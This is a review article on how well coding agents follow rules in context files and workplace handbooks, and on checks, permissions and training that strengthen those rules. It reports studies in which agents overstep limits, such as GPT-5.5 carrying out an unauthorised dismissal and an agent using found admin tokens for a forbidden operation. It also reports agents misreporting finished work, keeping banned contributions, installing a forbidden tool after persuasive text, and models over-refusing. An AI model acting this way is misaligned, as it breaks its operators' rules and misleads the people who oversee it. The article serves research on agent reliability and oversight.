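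Researchers often infer dilution from models' behaviour, but a decline in compliance or response quality doesn't identify its cause. Bad examples in earlier responses could produce the same decline. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues (2024) found that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and suggested fading attention as a cause. *Rhea* (2025) uses the terms "attention drift" and "attention dilution" for declines in compliance and response quality. In *Drift No More?* (2025), a rival model based on random fluctuations predicts that drift levels off instead of growing steadily.

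Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how a prompt's influence fades inside several small models. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the model's internal states, so any remaining difference had to come from the prompts. In the deeper layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−α, where t is the amount of shared text and α is between about 0.55 and 0.7. When α is 0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the texts were no longer than about 2,000 tokens.

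To test whether dilution caused the fading, Xiang increased attention to the prompt by an amount that grew with the length of the text. In one of the last layers of the smallest model, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25. When Xiang applied the same boost to a stretch of later text as a control, α fell only to 0.53. Dilution therefore seems to be a cause of the fading in this model. Xiang also warns that attention weights can be misleading, because a head may give a token a lot of weight without taking useful information from it.

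A model can keep following a rule even as its internal trace of that rule fades. Xiang found that the prompt's language was still recognisable after 512 tokens of freely generated text, but its details and genre were not. The model had begun in that language and continued from its own text. Similarly, a coding agent could keep using `print` because its earlier functions use it, even if the original rule now has little direct influence.

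Xiang also tested an instruction to answer only in French. A moderate boost to attention raised the share of answers that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote entirely in French from 31 to 94 percent. In eight-turn conversations with the 1.5-billion-parameter version, 78 percent were entirely in French without a boost, compared with 84 and 91 percent at two boost strengths. Each condition had only 32 conversations, so these gains could be due to chance. Constant boosts worked about as well as boosts of the same average size that grew with length. Extra attention to an instruction can evidently help, but that doesn't prove that lost attention caused the original failures.

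*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) also found that extra attention to instructions helps models follow them. Adding a constant to the attention scores of instruction tokens in Llama 3 8B matched or outperformed prompting alone and several other steering methods across 15 tasks, including personas and general questions.

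Their theory describes a simplified model in which m applicable instructions compete with n other statements. The boost multiplies the influence needed to override an instruction by roughly

(m × eᴮ + n) ÷ (m + n).

When B is 2 and there is one instruction, the factor is 1.64 against nine competing statements but only 1.06 against 99, so the same boost helps much less when more statements compete. The theory also predicts that too large a boost will make the model overlook details of the task.

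Dilution could also explain why some rules in a file fail before others, if it weakens every rule's push equally. Suppose the push falls from 6 to 3. A default with a starting rate of 50 percent would rise from 0.2 to 5 percent, which might go unnoticed, while one with a starting rate of 99 percent would rise from 20 to 83 percent. This might be why, in Gamage's experiment, Mistral kept including the incident ID but went back to bullet points, although Gamage didn't measure the starting rates needed to check this.

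But text length alone can't explain the results. In Gamage's tests, two sets of tool descriptions of similar length had very different effects, and McMillan found no detectable loss of compliance when the context file grew to 500 lines. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of unrelated prose between a false fact and the question. The share of answers that followed the false fact rose from 29 to 93 percent in one Pythia model, but fell by as much as 28 points in some Qwen3 models and 39 points in some Ministral models. In Rana's much shorter prompts, attention to the ban was almost the same whether the model obeyed or not. Dilution probably contributes to decay in long sessions, but nobody has shown how much of the decay in a coding agent it explains.

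### Why a project rule differs from a false fact

Experiments with false facts test both whether the model accepts a statement as true and whether it follows the text it is given. Ignoring "The capital of France is London" can be the correct response, because the statement is false. A project rule such as "Report warnings with print()" tests only whether the model follows the text, because the rule is neither true nor false. A model that ignores the rule has disobeyed an instruction.

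In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open-weight models 3,462 false facts, each worded in 19 ways, to test how wording affects belief. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" persuaded the models more often than most other forms, while "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was among the least persuasive. But even the commands only required the models to accept a claim.

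Larger models and models trained to follow instructions tended to accept fewer of these false claims. The same training could also make them better at following project rules, so resisting false claims need not make a model less obedient. In Jeripity Venkata's study, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini accepted almost every false sentence by default but were also the best at disregarding it when instructed to. How readily a model accepts claims in its context is therefore a poor guide to how well it will follow a rule placed there.

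A factual question also requires only one answer, and the question itself brings up the conflict. With a project rule, the agent has to recognise each action in a session that the rule applies to and follow the rule every time. If the agent has a 2 percent chance of reverting to its habit at each of 50 independent choices, it has only a 36 percent chance of following the rule in all of them.

In practice the choices depend on each other. Once an agent has written `import logging` at the top of a file, `logger` becomes a more natural continuation at the next status message, so an early reversion to habit can make later ones more likely.

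## Compliance in real repositories and with workplace policies

In a real project, an agent deals with many rules, existing code and long sessions at once. Outsiders rarely see the sessions, but they can see the commits, which are the saved changes in the project's history. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* compared 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with the context files in force at the time. The study covered 268 public repositories and 621 versions of their context files.

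### Turning instructions into automatic checks

The researchers had a language model pick out instructions that were explicit, asked for a concrete action and would leave evidence in the changed files. For each of the 6,552 that qualified, another model wrote ten small programs to check compliance. For a rule that method names must use camelCase, for example, a program would inspect the method names in the changed files. The model also wrote ten pairs of invented commits to test the programs, with one commit in each pair following the instruction and the other breaking it. The researchers accepted a program if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another of the ten programs largely agreed with it. This gave 4,123 instructions with an accepted program, and 2,053 of those instructions applied to at least one real commit.

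Agents followed the average instruction in 59.8 percent of the commits it applied to, but few instructions had rates near that average. Agents always followed 54.4 percent of the instructions, never followed 37.3 percent, and sometimes followed the other 8.3 percent. Small samples explain part of this split, because half the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and 540 applied to just one. But even among instructions that applied to at least five commits, agents followed 86.2 percent either always or never.

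Faulty checks could produce the same pattern. When one of the researchers reviewed 94 of the accepted programs by hand, only 67 (71.3 percent) checked what the instruction required. The most common mistake was treating an example as the rule, such as requiring a filename that the context file gave only as an illustration. A program like that would fail nearly every commit. Many programs were also too lenient, and 62.3 percent of them passed a commit with nothing relevant in it. The researchers excluded commits without the right type of file, but a commit can change a Python file without touching anything the rule covers. These two errors push the average in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

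| Kind of instruction | Instructions checked | Average compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running | 62 | 69.9 |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6 |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2 |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3 |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2 |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2 |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0 |

Of the differences between categories, only the one between implementation details and testing remained when the researchers required more commits per instruction. Development process has the lowest figure in the table, but only seven of its instructions applied to five or more commits.

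Average compliance was 66.0 percent for Copilot, 52.2 percent for Claude Code and 51.2 percent for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code also held up, but its lead over Codex did not. Each product had its own context files in its own set of projects, so Copilot may have had easier rules.

### What commits leave out

Nobody ran these agents without the instructions, so some of the compliance may be coincidence, as the researchers acknowledge.

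Commits also leave out work that people corrected or rejected. If a programmer noticed a broken rule and told the agent to fix it before committing, the commit counts as compliant. If the programmer threw the work away, there may be no commit to count. Both would make agents look more compliant than they were. On the other hand, the checking programs read whole files, so they could count violations that were there before the agent started.

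In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing agents with and without the rules. They turned the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects into 823 programs that check compliance, then had agents fix 500 real bugs and prepare a pull request for each. They used four models in two harnesses. In one condition, the prompt gave the address of the documentation and told the agent to look at it first. Agents obtained any of the policy text in only 12.6 percent of these runs, so this condition is close to a baseline without rules. In the other condition, the rules were in a single local file, which agents opened in 91.6 percent of runs.

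Compliance was about 57 percent without the rules and 66 percent with them, so supplying the rules prevented about a fifth of the violations that would otherwise have occurred. The table shows the results for one of the two harnesses. The last column is approximate because an agent's actions affect which rules apply.

| Kind of rule | Compliance, address only (%) | Compliance, rules in a local file (%) | Violations prevented |
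|---|---|---|---|
| Commit conventions | 59.9 | 87.0 | 68% |
| Code quality | 41.1 | 56.1 | 25% |
| Pull request and release details | 36.4 | 51.6 | 24% |
| Use of AI | 15.3 | 26.6 | 13% |
| Tests | 67.4 | 71.4 | 12% |
| Language and framework style | 84.0 | 85.1 | 7% |
| Documentation | 62.7 | 61.1 | None |

Language style had the highest compliance in the first condition, but supplying the rules made almost no difference to it. Dang and colleagues think models write in the usual style by default. Commit conventions are more arbitrary. Commit messages in Django, a web framework, must be in the past tense, end with a full stop and include issue numbers, while Flask, another framework, forbids issue numbers. An agent can't satisfy both projects by habit, and the file helped most with these rules.

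The researchers also recorded what the agents did while they worked. Among runs that fixed the bug, 50.3 percent of the violations were in these actions, such as saving a change without first running the tests. A study of finished commits would miss most of these violations. The checks were somewhat more reliable than those in the commit study, and human reviewers accepted 87.2 percent of a sample of 150.

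### Passing most checks but not all of them

One broken rule can make a pull request unacceptable, so the average compliance rate is a poor guide to how often an agent follows every rule in a task. Ding and colleagues measured both with OctoBench, the main part of which has 217 coding tasks and 7,098 yes-or-no checks, an average of 32.7 per task. The checks cover the system prompt, tool descriptions, context files and the user's request, among other sources, and a panel of three language models judged them. The eight models tested passed 79.8 to 85.6 percent of the checks on average, but passed every check in only 9.7 to 28.1 percent of tasks.

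As in Eliav's essay experiment, some of this gap arises because the chance of failing at least one check grows with the number of checks. An agent that passes each of 33 independent checks 98 percent of the time passes all of them about 51 percent of the time (0.98³³). At 90 percent per check, it passes all of them about 3 percent of the time (0.90³³).

The real models did much better than this calculation predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 85.6 percent of its checks. If its failures were independent, it would complete a task without a failure less than 1 percent of the time, but it did so 28.1 percent of the time. Not every check applies in every run, but even with 20 checks the prediction would be below 5 percent.

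The failures must therefore cluster in certain runs. If Opus passed every check in 28.1 percent of tasks, it passed about 80 percent of the checks in the rest. Failures would be expected to cluster if some tasks are harder than others. One mistake can also fail several checks at once. For example, an agent that never opens a skill description is likely to break most of the rules in it. Multiplying the pass rates of individual rules therefore underestimates how often an agent passes every check, although 28.1 percent is still low.

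Results also varied between harnesses. Opus passed every check in 20.0 percent of tasks in Kilo, 28.4 percent in Claude Code and 40.2 percent in Droid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in Claude Code (16.7 percent) and worst in Kilo (4.4 percent). The published averages imply that most tasks ran in Claude Code, so the figures for Kilo and Droid are less certain. Unlike Harness-IF, OctoBench has no separate score for against-prior rules, so it can't show how many failures were reversions.

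### Following the file without solving more tasks

Teams often write context files hoping that agents will solve more tasks. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* with four agents, each a harness paired with a model. The agents attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard collection of real software problems, and 138 from less popular projects whose developers had written context files. They attempted the tasks with no context file, with a model-generated one and, where available, with the developers' own.

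The agents clearly paid attention to the context files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. Part of that difference may exist because projects whose files don't mention uv may not use it. But on the same tasks, agents also used uv more with the context file than without it.

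Context files had little effect on task success. Model-generated files lowered the share of tasks solved by 0.5 percent on SWE-bench and 2 percent on the other tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 percent. None of these changes was statistically significant. The generated files also raised costs by 20 percent or more, and the developers' files by up to 19 percent. Agents with a context file ran more tests and read more of the project, which suggests they were following instructions that didn't help with the task.

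*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same in a smaller experiment with Claude Code and Codex, with 17 tasks from three Python projects and 288 scored runs.

| Context supplied | Claude Code, runs solved | Codex, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 45 | 30 of 51 |
| AGENTS.md in the prompt | 25 of 45 | 29 of 51 |
| Reference pages the agent could open | 25 of 45 | 27 of 51 |

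These numbers can't rule out a useful benefit, because Khatri calculates that an experiment of this size would detect even a 30-point improvement only 57 percent of the time. Khatri also found that in the near misses, the agents had mostly lacked skill, not information. In one task, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired but wrote code that retried after a failure, a mistake that a line about code style would not have prevented.

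One file, which warned that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes, did seem to change how Claude Code worked. The agent ran the full suite 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average run time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. Khatri noticed this only after the experiment, in a handful of tasks from one project, so it may not hold elsewhere.

A success rate based on tests is the wrong measure for many project rules. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, supplying the rules raised compliance by almost nine points, while the share of bugs fixed stayed at 82 to 83 percent. A maintainer who wants commit messages in the past tense benefits from higher compliance, even though no test checks the tense.

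### Projects that ban or restrict AI contributions

Some open-source projects have responded to large numbers of AI-written pull requests with rules for AI agents. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tests whether agents follow four kinds of rules: bans on AI contributions, requirements to disclose AI use, required checks before submission, and steps reserved for a human. The benchmark has 106 issues from 49 repositories, and the four agents used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

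Without help, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. The researchers then added either a general reminder or the exact rule to AGENTS.md. Separately, they followed up on runs that had broken the rule by sending the agent one message that named the rule and asked for a correction. The table gives the range of compliance across the four agents.

| Rule | No help | Reminder | Rule quoted | After feedback |
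|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Do not contribute | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | Not tested | Not tested | 0–33% |

GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92 percent of runs both without help and with the rule quoted, so its high score reflects habit rather than the rule. GPT-5.3-Codex ran them in 4 percent of runs without help and 8 percent with the rule quoted, but in every run after feedback. It could evidently follow the rule, but a line in AGENTS.md wasn't enough to make it do so.

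In their disclosures, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, which the researchers counted as a violation. This is partly why GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55 percent compliance after feedback.

The bans were much harder to enforce. Even after a feedback message named the ban and asked the agent to withdraw its work, GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs, and Sonnet withdrew in only 7 of 30. It was less clear that the agents had broken the bans before this message, because the user had asked for the fix and the agents had only prepared a pull request in a sandbox, which the user could still have decided not to submit. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents readily add a step but resist undoing their work, perhaps because training never rewarded them for stopping, though they didn't test that explanation. The results for leaving a step to a human are also tentative,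 with only nine or ten runs per agent.

### Long workplace policies

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on workplace policies with 65 tasks in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. In each task, the agent works in a fictional company with its own files, email and other services, and must follow a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. A typical request is to deal with the day's unread emails according to the handbook. Experts wrote ten basic handbooks, and every task changes some of the details, such as who can approve a payment or how long a laboratory result remains valid. An agent that relies on its knowledge of typical policies will therefore get some of these details wrong.

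Ordinary programs check the results against a total of 824 criteria, about 13 per task. About 28 percent of the criteria cover things the agent must not do. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

Claude Fable 5 had the best score, at 36.2 percent, and the best model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 23.5 percent. Models often failed by a single criterion. Allowing one missed criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9 to about 46 percent, but raised GPT-5.5's only from 21.5 to about 32 percent, so GPT-5.5 more often missed more than one. These scores date from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

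Panavas and colleagues read the failed runs and found that agents often followed emailed instructions when the handbook required them to stop. In one task, only two named people could authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee at once. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every run the researchers examined. In one run, it searched for authorisation from the two named people, found none, and went ahead anyway.

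In other runs, the agent got a fact wrong or didn't check it. Claude Opus 4.8 found that an expense approval had come from a junior analyst, then reasoned its way to the false conclusion that the analyst was the company's financial controller. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on a laboratory result that had expired the day before, without opening the result, and reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Only the dismissal case looks much like a habit of carrying out requests overriding a rule. Even in that case, the researchers did not run the task without the handbook to see what the agent would do by default.

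The benchmark also has no version with a short handbook, so it can't show how much length matters. Panavas and colleagues suggest that a policy loses influence as the agent gets further from the point where it read the policy, but they didn't vary that distance. A simple control would repeat each task with only the relevant clauses, on a single page. The shorter text might help an agent that overlooked a rule or lost track of it, but probably not GPT-5.5 in the dismissal case, since it had found the rule and looked for the required authorisation.

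## What instructions alone can and cannot secure in deployed agents

Whether a written rule is enough depends on how much harm a violation does and how many chances the agent has to commit one. Suppose an agent follows a rule 98 percent of the time, and the rule applies 100 times in a week. The table shows what to expect with the rule alone and with an added check that catches 90 percent of violations before they take effect. The last row assumes that failures are independent.

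| | Rule alone | Rule plus check |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per opportunity | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected violations in 100 opportunities | 2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one | 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% | 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18% |

Two violations a week are a minor nuisance if the rule is about naming variables, because a reviewer can fix them. But if the rule forbids deleting customer data, even the 18 percent risk is far too high, and reducing it to 1 percent would take a check that catches about 99.5 percent of violations.

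McMillan found that the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6 percent with each function the agent wrote, so a 98 percent compliance rate may not last a whole session. A check can also miss one type of action entirely. For example, a check that recognises deletions made through the file system but not through a database command may catch 90 percent of deletions overall and none of the database ones.

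If the check wrongly stops 5 percent of the 98 compliant actions, it will raise about five false alarms for every two real ones. People who see mostly false alarms may start approving everything.

### Ways to strengthen a written rule

Telling agents which source takes priority has good experimental support. Xu and Wu added one sentence that gave the code priority over an outdated file, and agents followed the code in about nine out of ten choices. The sentence also asked agents to report each inconsistency, so the experiment can't separate the effect of stating the priority from that of having to look for conflicts.

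Some evidence also supports removing outdated rules. In Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment, agents made better choices with no standards file than with an outdated one. That comparison involved removing the whole file. Xu and Wu did not test deleting only the outdated lines, which is what most teams would do.

The evidence for naming a replacement is less direct. Each rule in *AgentGuard* (2026) states when it applies, what to avoid, any exceptions, and what to do instead. A proper test would give agents the same rules with and without the replacement. Gamage's results show that a replacement isn't always enough. Mistral increasingly broke the rule "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points", going back to bullet points even though the rule named an alternative.

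It is hard to judge how well repeating rules prevents decay in long sessions. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral, and says this restores compliance, but none of the three conditions in Gamage's experiment repeated a rule. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that inserts short reminders just before the decisions they concern. Its developers report better compliance, especially when the reminders arrive as user messages rather than system messages.

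Guo and colleagues tested repetition in conflicts between instructions of different rank, but not in long coding sessions. Repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the lower-ranking one made GPT-5 Mini more likely to follow the right instruction, but slightly reduced its general ability. After they had trained the model to resolve such conflicts, repetition and similar measures brought little further benefit and more loss of general ability.

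Reminding an agent of an instruction once may not have a lasting effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested models that had to keep a running count while irrelevant text arrived at every step. After a single exact reminder of the count, 8 of 15 runs recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of those 8 later went wrong again. This evidence is indirect, because keeping a count differs from following a rule.

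The content of a reminder may also matter less than it seems. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the context from various points in real coding sessions and asked models unrelated questions. Many models answered less like their usual assistant selves, for instance by naming a favourite programming language. Adding an exchange of about 78 tokens, with a reminder of the assistant's identity and an example of the required output, largely restored their usual manner. It also raised compliance with four other strict output formats by 8.1 percentage points, but an exchange with the same structure and no identity reminder did just as well. Some of the benefit may therefore come from interrupting the session.

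Reminders that respond to a lapse look more promising than reminders on a schedule. In simulated conversations, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* found that instructions about the specific behaviour that had slipped worked better than frequent fixed reminders, although this was an exploratory comparison between separate runs. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that agents often ignored a line in AGENTS.md but corrected themselves after a message that named the broken rule.

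### Whether to write prohibitions or requirements

*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to write prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and to be wary of requirements, such as "follow code style". Its experiments measured whether rules helped an agent fix bugs, not whether the agent obeyed the rules.

Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 three times on each of 500 software problems, then kept 58 that it had solved once or twice. They tested the agent on these 58 with no CLAUDE.md file and with seven kinds of file. It solved 50.0 percent of the problems without rules and between 56.9 and 63.8 percent with them. Rules picked at random did as well as a hand-written set, and rules for the wrong kind of project did about as well as rules for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having any rules at all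 makes the agent more careful.

That conclusion relies heavily on the 50.0 percent baseline, which came from one run per problem. In the researchers' next experiment, the baseline averaged 60.3 percent over three runs, and a baseline that high would erase most of the benefit. No single kind of file differed significantly from having no file. All seven kinds beat the baseline, which the researchers treat as evidence of a real effect (p = 0.008), but all seven were compared with the same baseline, so one unlucky set of runs without rules would make every kind look helpful.

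The advice about prohibitions comes from an experiment with 18 rules and 35 problems that removed one rule at a time. Removing any of three rules, all prohibitions, lowered the success rate by more than five percentage points, including a 20-point drop without the ban on unrelated refactoring. The success rate rose by more than five points when any of four other rules was removed, and all four were requirements. Removing any of the other 11 made little difference. The pattern was no longer statistically significant with a ten-point threshold.

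In another of their tests, the agent received only one rule at a time. The ban on installing new dependencies was among the most harmful rules. With it, the agent failed 4 of 17 tasks it had previously solved. This contradicts part of the pattern, since the same ban had looked helpful as part of the full set. But the agent also failed about two of the 17 on a second attempt with no rules, so these differences are close to chance.

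The ban on refactoring may well help with bug fixes, where unrelated changes can break tests but rarely fix them. But the study is weak evidence for preferring prohibitions in general, and it gives no reason to expect agents to follow them more reliably than other instructions.

### Turning rules into executable checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns the context file into programs that check the agent's work. It first splits the file into separate rules and records the headings above each one. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests, so a language model rewrites the rule to say so. The model then sorts the rules into four groups: commands, source code, project structure, and design principles that require judgement.

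For the first three groups, Claude Code writes a small Python program for each rule, and ContextCov tests that the program runs. Developers can inspect and edit these programs. For design principles, Claude Code writes criteria for a language model to apply.

ContextCov also wraps commands such as `npm`. If the context file forbids `npm run compile`, the wrapper stops the command and shows the agent which rule it broke. Other programs check the agent's code and report the file, line and rule for each violation. The agent then corrects the problem, and in the experiment it could receive up to five rounds of feedback. Violations of design principles produce only a warning, because the language model may be wrong.

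Ambiguous rules get the strictest reading, so "Use pnpm" blocks the package managers npm, yarn and bun throughout the project, even if the maintainers meant it for only one folder. Sharma prefers false alarms to missed violations because developers can fix a false alarm by making the rule more precise.

The experiment covered 300 tasks from 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. A model wrote an AGENTS.md file for each project from its contributor documentation, linter settings and test configuration. ContextCov turned these files into 788 checks: 296 for commands, 241 for source code, 158 for project structure and 93 for design principles.

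| Condition | Final changes with no detected violation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| AGENTS.md and criticism from another model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| AGENTS.md and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

ContextCov reduced the share of changes with a violation from 33.0 percent with AGENTS.md alone to 11.7 percent. All the remaining violations were in source code. ContextCov also increased the average task time from 328 to 422 seconds.

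The 88.3 percent figure overstates ContextCov's performance because the same checks that corrected the agent also scored the result. If a check encoded a rule incorrectly, the agent was steered toward the wrong behavior and then given credit for it. Such mistakes were fairly common. Human reviewers agreed with 82.8 percent of the 384 flagged violations they examined in the projects' existing code. Sharma did not measure how many violations the checks missed. Rules drawn from linter settings are also unusually easy to check, so coverage would probably be lower for the context files that teams write themselves.

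The comparison with the critic model is doubtful too. The paper reports 151 clean changes and 1.01 violations per change for this condition under both the executable checks and the critic. One pair of figures may be a copy of the other, in which case the 50.3 percent isn't comparable with the rest of the column.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, ran a smaller test that also measured what agents did without the rules. They built 19 tasks to test preferences that programmers had expressed when correcting coding agents. Six models satisfied 31.6 percent of the preferences without being told about them, 55.0 percent with all the rules in the prompt, and 70.1 percent when checks also examined their work. By the formula used earlier for the effect of a rule, the written rules prevented 34 percent of the violations that occurred without them, and the rules and checks together prevented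 56 percent. Agents given only the relevant rules satisfied 54.0 percent of the preferences, no better than when they were given all the rules.

The full TellOnce system first decides whether it can check a rule. It can use an ordinary program to check simple, unconditional rules, and it uses a language model for rules that require interpretation. If it can't produce a reliable check for a clear rule, it keeps the rule in the prompt as guidance. If the rule's meaning is unclear, it leaves the rule inactive. Many violations still got through in a separate test with simulated users. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 39.2 percent of the applicable preferences and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 68.8 percent.

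Agents can perform better when a failed check blocks them than when they are only shown the result. *EviACT* (2026) tested both approaches with the same checks on 300 software tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent solved 72.7 percent of the tasks when it could ignore the checks and 81.0 percent when it had to pass them before continuing. The checks covered steps in fixing a bug, such as whether the program compiled, so the experiment doesn't measure compliance with project rules.

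Safeguards can cause problems of their own. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) records 118 agent failures from one developer's work and the safeguards added in response. To stop agents from editing outdated copies of files, the developer set up a timer that regularly fetched the latest version. The timer also ran while agents were working on the files, which caused new failures.

### Permissions, and rules that software cannot express

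Restricting an agent's permissions can prevent violations that a check might fail to recognise. For example, an agent with a read-only database account can't delete a record through that account, whatever its instructions are. ContextCov's command wrapper is weaker because it catches `npm` when the agent calls it by name, but an agent could bypass it by giving the program's full path. Sharma describes the wrapper as protection against a well-intentioned agent's mistakes, not a security sandbox.

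In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tried to compare a written rule with a barrier the agent couldn't change, a filter between the agent and a simulated online service. Agents behind the filter attempted a forbidden request in five of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it. The filter blocked every attempt. All five came from OpenCode with a DeepSeek model.

Because of a setup mistake, the filter was always active when the agents used the online service, with or without the rules file, so the experiment can't show how well the file would have worked alone. The file may have helped, since OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs without the file and in none of the five with it. But in one run with the file, OpenCode tried a different administrator token on a forbidden operation, and the filter stopped it.

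Giving a written rule too much weight can also do harm. Dhuri's file told agents to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. The tasks did not ask for them. Codex followed the rule about keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. The other three agents followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

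Permissions work best for actions that are never acceptable. A permission can stop an agent from deleting anything in a folder, but it can't easily protect only the files that someone still needs. Splitting a broad tool into narrower ones can help. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents with written guidelines did worse than agents without them in several categories of misbehaviour. It attributes this to general-purpose tools that were too coarse for the careful edits the guidelines required, and combines the guidelines with more specialised tools.

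Some rules can't be enforced by permissions or checked reliably by a program. "Handle relevant edge cases", "ask when the request is ambiguous" and "do not overstate what you have tested" all depend on what the agent should have known or noticed. A program can require a section headed "Tests", but it can't decide whether that section gives a fair impression. A second model can judge such cases, though it will make some errors, and a person still has to read the work when the decision is important.

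### Changing the default through training

Training can make the desired behaviour the default, so that it doesn't depend on a line in the prompt. Guo and colleagues built IH-Challenge, a dataset for training models to follow the instruction hierarchy. Each exercise pairs a simple high-ranking instruction, such as including the word "kiwi", with a program that grades the response. An attacking model writes a conflicting message, tries it on the model in training, and revises it to be more effective. Reinforcement learning then favours the responses that pass.

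After this training, GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests of such conflicts rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Its scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but its win rate against an older model, o1, in ordinary conversations fell from 71 to 66 percent, and a measure of how much users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The training also had to include exercises in which refusing was the wrong answer. Without them, the model refused harmless requests more often, and its helpfulness score in safety tests was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

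This method teaches a model which source to obey, but not the conventions of any project. Evidence on fine-tuning an agent to one project's conventions is scarce. The closest work is *OPRD* (2026), which aims to train the effect of reminders into coding agents, but its reminders address general failures in coding tasks rather than one team's preferences.

Agent makers seem to be moving some general rules from prompts into models. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, found that the prompts for the newest Codex models no longer include a rule about commits or warnings against unrequested extras. The study's interpretation is that the models have absorbed those norms. Prompts are still useful because they are quick to change, while reversing a trained habit would require more training and fresh tests for side effects. For example, the study found that the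 makers of another agent, Mistral Vibe, replaced a ban on making commits with instructions for making them.

Most project conventions are better supplied in context than trained into the model, because two projects can require opposite commit styles and the same agent may work on both in one day. Training suits behaviour that should be the same everywhere and has to persist when a session becomes long or a summary drops a rule. However, it requires access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, and the team may have to repeat it when the next model comes out.

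### Obedience as evidence of safety

The encouraging reading for safety is that plain instructions can change an agent's behaviour with little effort, particularly when the model has been trained to follow them. When Guo and colleagues put a written safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 percent in the original GPT-5 Mini to 0.7 percent in the trained version, without a loss of helpfulness. An operator can also read such a policy, adapt it to a particular use and correct its mistakes.

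An agent's compliance with easily checked rules may be poor evidence that it follows the others. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an agent that guided people through reflective questions. The agent kept to a two-sentence limit in 72 percent of its replies and used the scripted ending in 98 percent of sessions, but it did not follow rules about its general manner, such as not being overly agreeable. Gamage raises a related concern about monitoring. If a monitor checks only for the required incident ID, an agent that always includes it will appear compliant even when the same response breaks a prohibition.

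An agent's own report can mislead in a similar way. In 11 of Codex's 36 steps with Dhuri's rules file, the agent reported that the task was complete and all tests had passed. Its own tests had passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did, so the task was not complete.

Persuasive wording can also lead an agent to follow one legitimate instruction and break another. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent with a general instruction to be resourceful and a specific instruction not to install a certain tool. After the agent read a forwarded message that made the general instruction more salient, it installed the tool. The paper concludes that software needs to enforce prohibitions of this kind.

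### When a default should resist instructions

If any instruction could remove any default, whoever controlled the prompt would control the agent. An agent whose defaults are easy to override helps a developer who wants `print` instead of `logging`, but it also helps someone who wants it to steal passwords. It is therefore useful for an agent to have some refusals that no prompt can remove.

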